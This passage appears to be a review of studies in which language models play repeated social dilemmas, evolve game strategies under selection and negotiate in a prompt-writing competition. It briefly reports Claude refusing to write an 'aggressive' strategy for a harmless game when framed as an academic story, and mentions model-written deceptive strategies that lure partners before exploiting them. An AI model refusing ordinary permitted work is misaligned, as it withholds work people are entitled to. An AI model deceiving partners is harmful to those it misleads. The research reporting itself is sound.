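The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The prompts instructed each player to maximise its own points, labelled the moves A0, A1 and so on, and did not name the game. In each round, a player assigned a probability to each move, and the software drew a move from those probabilities.

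| Game | Cooperating means | Points each if all cooperate | Points each if all defect | Most a lone defector can earn | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Helping the partner | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Public goods, three players | Paying 1 point into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Naming 5, the highest of the numbers 2 to 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
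| Trust game | Investing (first player) or sharing the returns (second player) | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.625 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players who name the same number each earn that number. If the numbers differ, both start from the lower one, and the player who named it gains 2 points while the other loses 2. The best reply to a 5 is 4, the best reply to a 4 is 3, and players who reason this way both end up at 2. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, and the second decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the second earns 20 and the first earns nothing.

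The last column shows the grim trigger threshold from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, applied to each game. The prompts gave an 80% chance of another round, which is above the threshold in all four games. But Tewolde and colleagues ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. The first round makes up about a fifth of each score.

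### One partner or many

With a fixed partner, players saw the last three rounds they had played together. With changing partners, they met randomly chosen players each round and saw those players' records. A short record covered a player's own last three rounds. A fuller record also showed what that player's former partners had done before meeting it, and what their partners had done before that.

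The table puts average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Game | Single round | Fixed partner | Changing partners, short records | Changing partners, fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
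| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In a single round, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating in about half its moves, though in about a fifth of them in the public goods game. The models therefore cooperated with a fixed partner because more rounds might follow, and their higher scores there can't come from a general habit of cooperating.

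Changing partners cut the average score by nearly half even with short records. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the players' total, so these scores are also cooperation rates, weighted toward early rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% of moves to 41%.

Scores in the other two games need more careful interpretation. In the trust game, the players' total is 20 whenever the first player invests and 8 whenever it does not, so the score measures only how often first players invested, not how often second players shared. In the traveler's dilemma, the total is twice the lower number, so the score is zero if either player names 2, even if the other names 5.

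For comparison, Tewolde and colleagues also tested two arrangements without repeating the game. Players could hand their move to a mediator, which cooperates only if enough others hand theirs over too, or they could sign contracts that pay players for cooperating. The mediator scored 0.70 and the contracts scored 0.80.

### First moves

Whether a model opened with cooperation depended heavily on the game. In the first round with changing partners, when no player had a record yet, the models were slightly hesitant to cooperate in the trust game. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also defected often in the first round of these two games when they knew they would keep the same partners. Tewolde and colleagues do not mention similar reluctance in the prisoner's dilemma.

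The researchers suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because their training data contained so much about it. If so, the cooperative openings in the previous section's matches may be due in good part to the choice of game. Leaving out the game's name does not rule out the influence of training data, because models can still recognise the game. Gemini did so in one explanation that the researchers print, as GPT-4o had in the earlier test with flipped payoffs.

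Some of the games also make a cooperative opening riskier. In a three-player public goods game, a contributor can retaliate against a lone free-rider (a player that contributes nothing) only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the other contributor. In the traveler's dilemma, a player can undercut by a little or a lot, so naming 4 is a milder defection than naming 2.

### How models treated partners with a record

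After round one, models with changing partners defected between 80% and 100% of the time against players that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with players that had just cooperated than they had with strangers.

This may have causes other than the good record. Partners without a record appear only in round one, so the comparison is also between the first round and later ones. By the later rounds, a model might have met several defectors and become more cautious with everyone. The record of a partner that cooperated in the last round might also show defections in the two rounds before it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to introduce newcomers without records halfway through a game, or give models made-up records that differ in a single move.

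Punishing a player for defecting against someone else can also spread punishment to players that did nothing wrong. Suppose A defects against B, and C then meets A and defects to punish it. If D meets C next and sees only C's own moves, C looks like any other defector, so D defects too. Tit for tat players with a fixed partner can get stuck retaliating against each other, but the retaliation doesn't spread to other players.

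The fuller records contain the information needed to avoid this. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with changing partners if records go back far enough. Their proof uses a rule much like contrite tit for tat, under which C would keep its good standing after punishing A. In practice, the fuller records lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23.

### Why changing partners lowered cooperation

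*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later post by Tewolde, suggests that the models found the records hard to use. A player has to read a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond, and more information may just get in the way. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When partners changed, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended, more than in any other condition. Tewolde adds that the players had no way to agree on which past moves deserved punishment.

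*Gossip-Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self-Interested LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to reach such agreement. Agents that witness a move broadcast a judgement of it to all the other agents. These agents consider the judgements along with their own experience before acting, so they don't have to interpret a bare list of moves.

One result in *CoopEval* suggests that confusing records are only part of the explanation. *CoopEval* also tested a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner that cooperates. Full cooperation earned 5 points, and the models averaged 4.96 with changing partners and short records, 4.89 with fuller records and 4.79 with a fixed partner. The models could evidently cooperate with strangers when exploiting a cooperator gained them nothing, and fuller records barely lowered their scores.

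The researchers also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. With short records, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. They call this counterintuitive, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring could explain part of the drop. Round one makes up roughly 30% of the score at 0.7, 21% at 0.8 and 13% at 0.9. If cooperation began high and faded, identical play would score lower at a higher probability because the early rounds counted for less. With fuller records, cooperation fell from 47% to 36%, then rose to 41%. With a fixed partner, it stayed between 77% and 86% at all three probabilities.

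When the partners changed, players also faced a different mixture of models within one game, read a different kind of history and could no longer retaliate directly. Tewolde accepts that the experiment compares particular versions of these arrangements and that other versions might rank differently.

### Selection among the models

The average of 0.59 for fixed partners applies when all six players are equally common. But people might switch to the models that earn the most. To estimate the effect, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on its score against the current mixture. They started with equal shares and calculated 1,000 steps. At their growth rate of 0.1, a model that consistently earned 0.3 points more than another would gain about 3% on it at each step and be about 20 times as common after 100 steps.

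With fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In single rounds it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out.

The calculation reused the scores from matches already played, so no model learned anything. The population improved because models that did badly against the others became rare. In the public goods game, the final population earned 1.497 of a possible 1.5 points a round. The three models that often defected first would have earned much less against that population.

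| Model | Points a round against the final population |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.24 |

A permanent free-rider would earn 2 points a round from partners that always contributed. If its partners contributed only in the first round, it would average about 1.21. The three lowest scores are much closer to 1.21 than to 2, so the surviving models must have retaliated. Their success depended both on cooperating with each other and on not letting free-riders exploit them.

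For fixed partners, this is good evidence in favour of cooperating first and retaliating, though it comes from six players and only three repetitions of each match-up. There is no equivalent figure for changing partners, because players there earned their scores in mixed groups and the researchers could not work out what each model would earn as the mixture changed.

### Small open models with shuffled opponents

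Smaller and older models may not distinguish between fixed and changing partners at all. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five freely available models (Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-mini-MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B) each play 100 rounds with a fixed opponent and 100 with shuffled opponents. The prompts called the moves blue and yellow.

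Gao and Raffo compared the language models with an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and others, in which people cooperated in 56.1% of moves with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Most of the models' cooperation rates barely changed between the two conditions. Qwen cooperated in every round of both, and Falcon's rate stayed above 87%. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, the largest drop of any model. Llama cooperated more with shuffled partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

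These high rates do not show that the models had a sensible policy for strangers. In the shuffled condition, the model was told in the prompt that its opponent kept changing, but it played against a single agent without memory. That agent couldn't respond to the model's moves, so defecting would have earned one more point in every round. The model also no longer saw a history of the opponent's moves, so Phi may have cooperated more because past defections were no longer listed, rather than because it expected new partners.

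Each condition consisted of one run per model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The prompt also told the models to act as a human with limited ability to compute strategies, which makes it hard to compare them with the players in *CoopEval*. Unlike the players in *CoopEval*, the models saw no records of their partners.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

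Several researchers have attributed low cooperation to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds and received 20 tokens in each round. Whatever they contributed to a common pool grew by 60%, and the pool's members shared it equally.

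Before each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1. A punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from its target. The prompts described the rules without setting a goal.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
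| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But the models also differ in other ways, including size and training. The three settings of o3-mini are a closer comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning, and the average contribution rose with more reasoning. At the highest setting, however, o3-mini contributed at least 15 tokens in about two thirds of cases and almost nothing in many of the others.

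In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without when it had a fixed partner. In single rounds, both versions nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that low cooperation in single games is no longer limited to reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train ordinary models on text that reasoning models produced, making the two kinds more alike. The instructions also differed. *CoopEval* told models to maximise their own points, and a model that follows this instruction in a single round should defect.

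The same experiment shows that punishment can lower earnings. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned about 48 tokens a round, which is what its contributions alone would have produced. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with punishments and earned about 41 tokens a round, although its contributions should have earned it about 47. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so a little over one per agent in each round would account for the loss. Because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, an agent could not track a group member's behaviour across rounds or tell whether a punished member had improved.

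### What a cooperative default towards strangers costs

In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative move lowers the player's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. With a fixed tit-for-tat partner, cooperating first is worthwhile at a continuation probability of 0.8.

With changing partners, the return has to come from other players who see the record. A move stays visible for three rounds, and the expected number of those rounds that take place is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. If a cooperative move raises each later partner's chance of cooperating by Δ, it pays for itself when

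2 × 1.95 × Δ > 1, or Δ > 0.26.

The threshold is the same in the public goods game, where a contributor gives up less but two partners see the record each time. It therefore makes sense for a self-interested agent to cooperate with strangers by default only if others cooperate with cooperators at least 26 percentage points more often than with defectors.

The models may have met this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with recent defectors at most 20% of the time but 41% of the time overall with short records, so they must have cooperated considerably more with everyone else. Part of that difference comes from round one, when they cooperated more with strangers, so it isn't clear how much a good record increased cooperation.

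Cooperating with strangers seems to lower a player's score more in the public goods game. A player that never contributes earns at least 1 point a round. With fuller records, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged only 0.95, so it contributed more often than its two partners combined. The version without reasoning averaged 0.99. These two models had defected less than the others in the first round, and they had the two lowest scores. Qwen3-30B, which had often started by defecting, had the highest score at 1.15.

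The ranking by joint payoff would be different. For each point Gemini contributed, it lost half a point and its partners gained one point in total, so the group gained even when nobody contributed in return.

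## Strategies written by language models under selection

A language model can also write its strategy before a match begins, instead of choosing one move at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write strategies, turned these into programs, and simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Anyone can read such a program before it plays and see its opening move and how it responds to the other player.

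### From an instruction to a population

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies when told to be aggressive, 25 when told to be cooperative and 25 when told to be neutral. ChatGPT-4o then translated all the descriptions into code. "Cooperative" refers to the instruction, so a strategy with that label could in principle open with defection.

Willis and colleagues repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game in game theory terms. A second asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. A third disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. When the story was about academics who could share or hide their findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy, so the team changed the setting to commercial engineering.

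Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. Each population had 12 players, all using strategies from the same model, and changed by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

1. Every player plays one match against each of the other 11. For each match, it draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random.
2. Each player's points from all its matches are added together.
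3. The computer picks one player to copy. A player with twice as many points is twice as likely to be picked.
4. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever its score.
5. The process repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that dies out can't return. If points made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the players. Aggressive players would take over in a third of runs that began with four players of each kind, and in two thirds of runs that began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players.

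In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar applied this protocol to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 500 runs per condition instead of the original 100. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* did the same for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

### How the strategies open and retaliate

In the original study, cooperative and neutral strategies tended to cooperate in round one and then play roughly tit for tat. Aggressive strategies usually started by defecting. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. Many of Claude's strategies, but none of ChatGPT-4o's, compared the two players' running totals.

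The published averages for the newer models give some idea of how their strategies played. Under the default prompt, Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies cooperated in 0.1% of rounds against aggressive ones and averaged 0.999 points per round, while the aggressive strategies averaged 1.004. These averages match a 1,000-round game in which the cooperative player cooperates once, loses that round 0 to 5, and then both players defect for the remaining 999 rounds. Either tit for tat or grim trigger would produce the same result against always defect.

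Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other and earned 1.00 point a round. When they met cooperative strategies, each side cooperated in about 30% of rounds and earned about 1.89. Each would have earned only 1.6 if both had cooperated in the same rounds, so they must have cooperated almost entirely in different rounds, as tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat do when they meet. Most likely, about three in five of the aggressive strategies defected first and then copied their partner, while the others kept defecting. Kimi K2.5's averages fit the same pattern.

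If that is right, most of Claude's aggressive strategies differed from tit for tat only in their first move. Two of them playing each other earned 1 point each in every round, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

### Why aggression loses from an equal start

GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost always defected. The table shows the average points per round for its aggressive and cooperative strategies under the default prompt.

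| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

In a population with four players of each kind, an aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative and four neutral. Its averages add up to 3 × 1.02 + 4 × 1.08 + 4 × 1.07, or about 11.7. A cooperative player meets four aggressive players, three cooperative and four neutral, and its averages add up to 4 × 1.07 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.90, or about 24.9.

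The aggressive player slightly outscores each cooperative partner but finishes with less than half as many points overall, because the cooperative players score so well with each other. If neutral players score about as well as cooperative ones, the player picked for copying is aggressive about 19% of the time, while the player removed is aggressive 33% of the time. Only 2% of the 500 runs ended with an all-aggressive population.

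The next table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive strategies won under the default prompt. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of error.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If points made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
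| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

### When most players start out aggressive

When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, most matches are against an aggressor, so results in those matches matter more. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against them. The cooperative players made up for this in their few matches with each other and with neutral players. A player of either attitude totals almost exactly 21.4 points over its 11 matches, which explains why aggression won 66% of runs, about its starting share.

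Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies averaged 1.89 against its aggressive strategies, which scored only 1.00 against each other. Even a single cooperative player among 11 aggressive players would have outscored them. In Axelrod's calculation, by contrast, a lone tit for tat player does worse than the permanent defectors around it. Many of Claude's aggressive strategies apparently answered cooperation with cooperation, so opening with cooperation was the better choice even without a cluster of other cooperators.

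Aggressive strategies survived best where they scored higher against each other than cooperative strategies scored against them. GLM-5.1 is the clearest case. With the story prompt, its aggressive strategies scored 1.54 against each other, while its cooperative strategies scored 1.17 against them. Aggressive strategies won 70% of the runs that they started in the majority.

### Noise

Noise made aggression more successful from an equal start for all ten models under all three prompts. Reciprocators earn less from each other when they retaliate after accidents. In the original study, two cooperative strategies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.99 points without noise and 2.07 with it. The two aggressive sets lost much less because they had little cooperation to disrupt.

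Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also hides aggression, because a player can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. More simply, when the attitudes' scores are closer together, chance decides more of the runs, and the results move towards 33% or 67%. This effect can't explain the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max, where aggression won 42% and 44% of runs from an equal start. Their aggressive strategies must have had an advantage in the noisy game.

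In both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies, however, the models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so the change in results reflects both the errors and the different strategies. The error rate is also high. At 10% per move, at least one of the two moves goes wrong in 19% of rounds, so these results may overstate the harm from occasional errors.

The story prompt reduced the damage from noise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies, which averaged 2.51 with each other under noise, compared with 2.07 under the default prompt. Willis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model accounted for accidents better when the prompt described a realistic situation.

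### When models revise their own strategies

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy made aggressive strategies more successful. Willis et al. and Zúñiga Bolívar both present this as a risk. The table compares the default prompt with this self-revision, both without noise.

| Model | Points per round between two aggressive strategies, default | Same, after revision | Runs won by aggression from 8 of 12, default | Same, after revision |
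|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.81 | 2.20 | 66% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.87 | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 2.43 | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.23 | 1.49 | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.99 | 2.16 | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 22% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.34 | 1.51 | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.00 | 1.77 | 19% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 17% | 38% |
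| GLM-5.1 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 45% | 55% |

Aggressive strategies won more often after revision for every model except ChatGPT-4o. But in all ten cases, revised aggressive strategies also earned more when playing each other, which means that they cooperated more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most. Its cooperative strategies initially cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, and revision narrowed that gap to 16 points.

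An "aggressive" takeover therefore did much less harm after revision. Assuming all-neutral populations earn as much as all-cooperative ones, the average final population of Claude strategies earned about 2.74 points a round under the default prompt and 2.66 after revision, even though aggressive strategies took over nearly five times as often. For Kimi K2.5, the same calculation gives a larger drop, from 2.67 to 2.46.

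In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, models rewrote their programs after studying tournament results, unlike the models above, which revised their strategies without seeing them play. They found cooperative strategies that outperformed standard reciprocators, but also deceptive ones that lured a partner into cooperating before exploiting it.

### What 500 runs can establish

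Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that the cooperative attitude won the most runs in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, though it did so in only 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. These counts are weak evidence about cooperation, because neutral strategies usually played much like cooperative ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cooperative and neutral attitudes each won 49% of runs, with a difference of four runs out of 500. The stronger result is that, without noise and from an equal start, the aggressive attitude won less than a third of runs for every model and prompt in all three studies.

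Running the simulation more times makes the results more precise for one particular set of strategies, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote another 25 strategies per attitude. Neither of the two later studies tested this. Under the default prompt, all 25 of Qwen3-Max's strategies for a given attitude had the same cooperation rate, so each set of 25 may amount to a single strategy. The significance tests in both preprints account only for variation between runs, which makes differences between models look more certain than they are.

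Another weakness of the May study was that each company's model translated its own strategies into code. A model that wrote good strategies but poor code could have looked more or less aggressive than it was. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini translated all four Chinese models' strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar presents using a single translator as a correction to the original study too, but that study had already used ChatGPT-4o for every translation.

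To check the translator's influence, he had DeepSeek V4 retranslate eight of the 75 strategies in each set. Aggression's share of wins moved by at most four percentage points. The winner changed between cooperative and neutral in five of 12 cases, which raised the number of cooperative winners from six to nine. Retranslating all 75 might have changed the results more.

Results varied about as much among the Chinese models as among the American ones. From an equal start, aggression won between 1% and 9% of runs for the four Chinese models and between 2% and 14% for the four American models in the May study, with an average of 5% in both groups. A model's country of origin was therefore a poor predictor of its strategies, and the company that developed it was not much better, since one Google model was at 2% and another at 14%.

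Both studies are preprints by a single author, and the May paper has already been corrected. In its first version, two of the Gemini 3.1 Pro sets had only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75 each. The corrected version still reports that aggression exceeded its starting share in two of 12 noisy conditions with an aggressive majority, but its results show three.

### Larger groups and the opposite conclusion

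Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using a design that differed from the earlier one in several ways. They reported that when users asked for selfish behaviour, newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for everyone than older ones did, and that selection usually favoured selfishness.

| | Two-player studies | Group study |
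|---|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma, 1,000 rounds | Three group games, 20 rounds |
| Players in a match | 2 | 4 or 64 under selection |
| Population | 12, all using one model | 512, choosing among six models |
| Attitudes | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Exploitative, collective |
| Selection | One player replaced at a time | All but the top 64 copy others, with 10% random changes |

The number of players in a match probably matters most. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares it equally, so a player that keeps its point earns 1 point more than a contributor in the same group. Unlike a reciprocator in the prisoner's dilemma, a contributor can't retaliate against one free-rider without also hurting the rest of the group. With 64 players, withholding a point lowers each other player's payoff by only about 0.03 points, which does little to deter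 free-riding.

Cooperators can still spread if some groups contain more of them than others, because those groups earn more. Chance often produces such differences between groups of four but seldom between groups of 64, which random mixing makes much alike. In the simulations, a collective attitude won only in groups of four sharing a natural resource. In the other five combinations of game and group size, exploitative strategies were the most common in every run. Groups of four captured 20%, 52% and 73% of the possible gains from cooperation in the three games, and groups of 64 captured 12%, 20% and 5%. No run with groups of four reached the 75% share that counted as takeover, so the winners in those runs were only the most common of 12 combinations of model and attitude.

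The resource game shows how much a first move can matter. If all players hold back, the resource fully recovers and each player earns 2 points a round, or 40 points over 20 rounds. If all take as much as they can in round one, each earns 4 points and nothing is left for the other 19 rounds, so later forgiveness cannot undo the loss.

A later version of the paper uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and prints the most typical public goods strategy for each model and attitude.

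| Model | Collective strategy | Selfish strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Cooperates first, then always cooperates if at least half the others did and sometimes if fewer did | Defects in the first two rounds and the last; otherwise sometimes cooperates if at least two others did |
| Gemini | Cooperates first, defects if too few others cooperate, then has a 50% chance each round of trying again | Defects first and last; otherwise may cooperate if enough players did |
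| GPT | Cooperates first, then defects after any round in which less than half the group cooperated | Defects first and last; cooperates only after sustained majority cooperation, and never again after two bad rounds in a row |

All three collective strategies open with cooperation and tolerate some defection, while the three selfish strategies open with defection but can respond to cooperation later. A group using only one of these selfish strategies would never start cooperating, for the same reason that two suspicious tit for tat players never do.

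Across the full sets of strategies, Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in round one. Willis and colleagues consider this a key reason why groups using Gemini held up best when many members were selfish, especially in the public goods game. But the sets also differ in how their strategies respond to other players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opening move.

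The claim about newer models comes from the first version, which tested six models that differed in more than age, so the effect of age can't be isolated. The three newest were commercial reasoning models, while the older three were openly available and two of them did not reason before answering. Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same strategies whether it was asked to be exploitative or collective, so it did better under the exploitative instruction partly because it didn't follow that instruction. DeepSeek R1, the older model that does reason, did best of all in exploitative public goods groups.

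The two-player studies give some support to the same claim. Under the default prompt, two aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 1.00 point each per round when playing each other, compared with 1.56 for two written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies earned 1.02, compared with 1.81 for ChatGPT-4o's. Under the other two prompts, the newer model's strategies did worse in two of four comparisons. More consistent defection lowered aggressive strategies' scores against each other and also made them easier for selection to remove, because reciprocators could refuse to cooperate with them. In groups, where defectors share in whatever the others contribute, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies defected just as consistently and were the most successful under selection.

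## Warm and ruthless agents in an AI negotiation competition

Two agents haggling over a used chair settle on a price through conversation rather than by choosing moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", and either can break off and deal with someone else. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a large competition of this kind, inspired by Axelrod's tournaments, and described it in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). Their main finding is that friendly agents generally did better than cold ones.

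### How the competition worked

Each entrant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate in any role. The preliminary round had 254 entrants and the final had 197. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice, so differences between agents came mainly from the prompts.

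In the preliminary round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, they negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other twice in each game, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

In the chair game, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell to the store for $40. Any price in between left both better off than no deal, so they had $80 to divide. An agent's "value claimed" is its gain over its outside alternative, or zero if the two fail to agree. The contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so both agents could gain by trading concessions. "Value created" is the sum of the two sides' points. Without a contract, each side got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

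After each negotiation, agents also rated their satisfaction. Entrants knew in advance that the judges would count these ratings, along with value claimed, value created and the number of messages. They therefore had a reason to write a friendly prompt even if friendliness did not get their agent a better deal.

To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and trying to understand the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests, for example with an ambitious first price. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

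These scores describe an agent's instructions, which do not always predict its behaviour. One entry, called Loser, was instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible and scored 0 on both scales. In the negotiation printed in the paper, it refused to sell its chair for less than $200 and lost the sale.

### More deals, on slightly worse terms

Agents reached a deal in 75% of the table negotiations and 63% to 69% of the final games. Warmer agents reached deals more often. The published results imply a difference of about ten percentage points in the final games, and nearly 20 in the table game, for a prompt rated 50 points warmer. An agent's own dominance had no significant effect on its chance of a deal in any game.

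The next table shows how an agent's own gain changed with a 50-point increase in warmth or dominance, calculated from the paper's regressions. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Game | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, when a deal was reached | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, when a deal was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6* | −$6* | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Chair | +$3* | −$1 | +$3* | +$4* |
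| Employment contract | +112 points* | −33 points* | +26 points | +28 points* |
| Rental contract | +226 points* | −90 points* | −17 points | +10 points |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they tended to earn less from each one. This may be because they conceded more. They may also have closed difficult deals that colder agents lost, which probably had worse terms.

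The paper's abstract describes dominant agents as especially effective at claiming value. The regressions support this for the chair game, but in the other three games dominance had no significant effect on an agent's earnings across all its negotiations.

Warmer agents also created more value and had more satisfied partners, largely because they reached more deals. Two agents who agreed on an employment contract nearly always created about 4,300 points between them, compared with 1,000 if they failed to agree. In the rental game, a deal was worth about 5,500. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on value created and almost no effect on the partner's satisfaction. In the chair game, 50 more points of warmth raised the partner's rating by about 0.25 across all negotiations, but by only 0.01 across those that ended in a deal.

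The satisfaction ratings came from language models, so they are only a rough guide to how people would feel. When a model rated earlier negotiations from a human participant's point of view, its ratings correlated with the participant's own at 0.58.

Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in earnings from one negotiation to the next, but much of that variation comes from the partner, the role and chance. The two scores explain more of the differences between agents' average earnings, roughly a tenth in the price games and a quarter in the contract games. Most of the difference between good and bad prompts came from other factors. The overall winner, NegoMate, made the model analyse its goals, limits and likely concessions before it negotiated.

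### Two sellers who asked for $150

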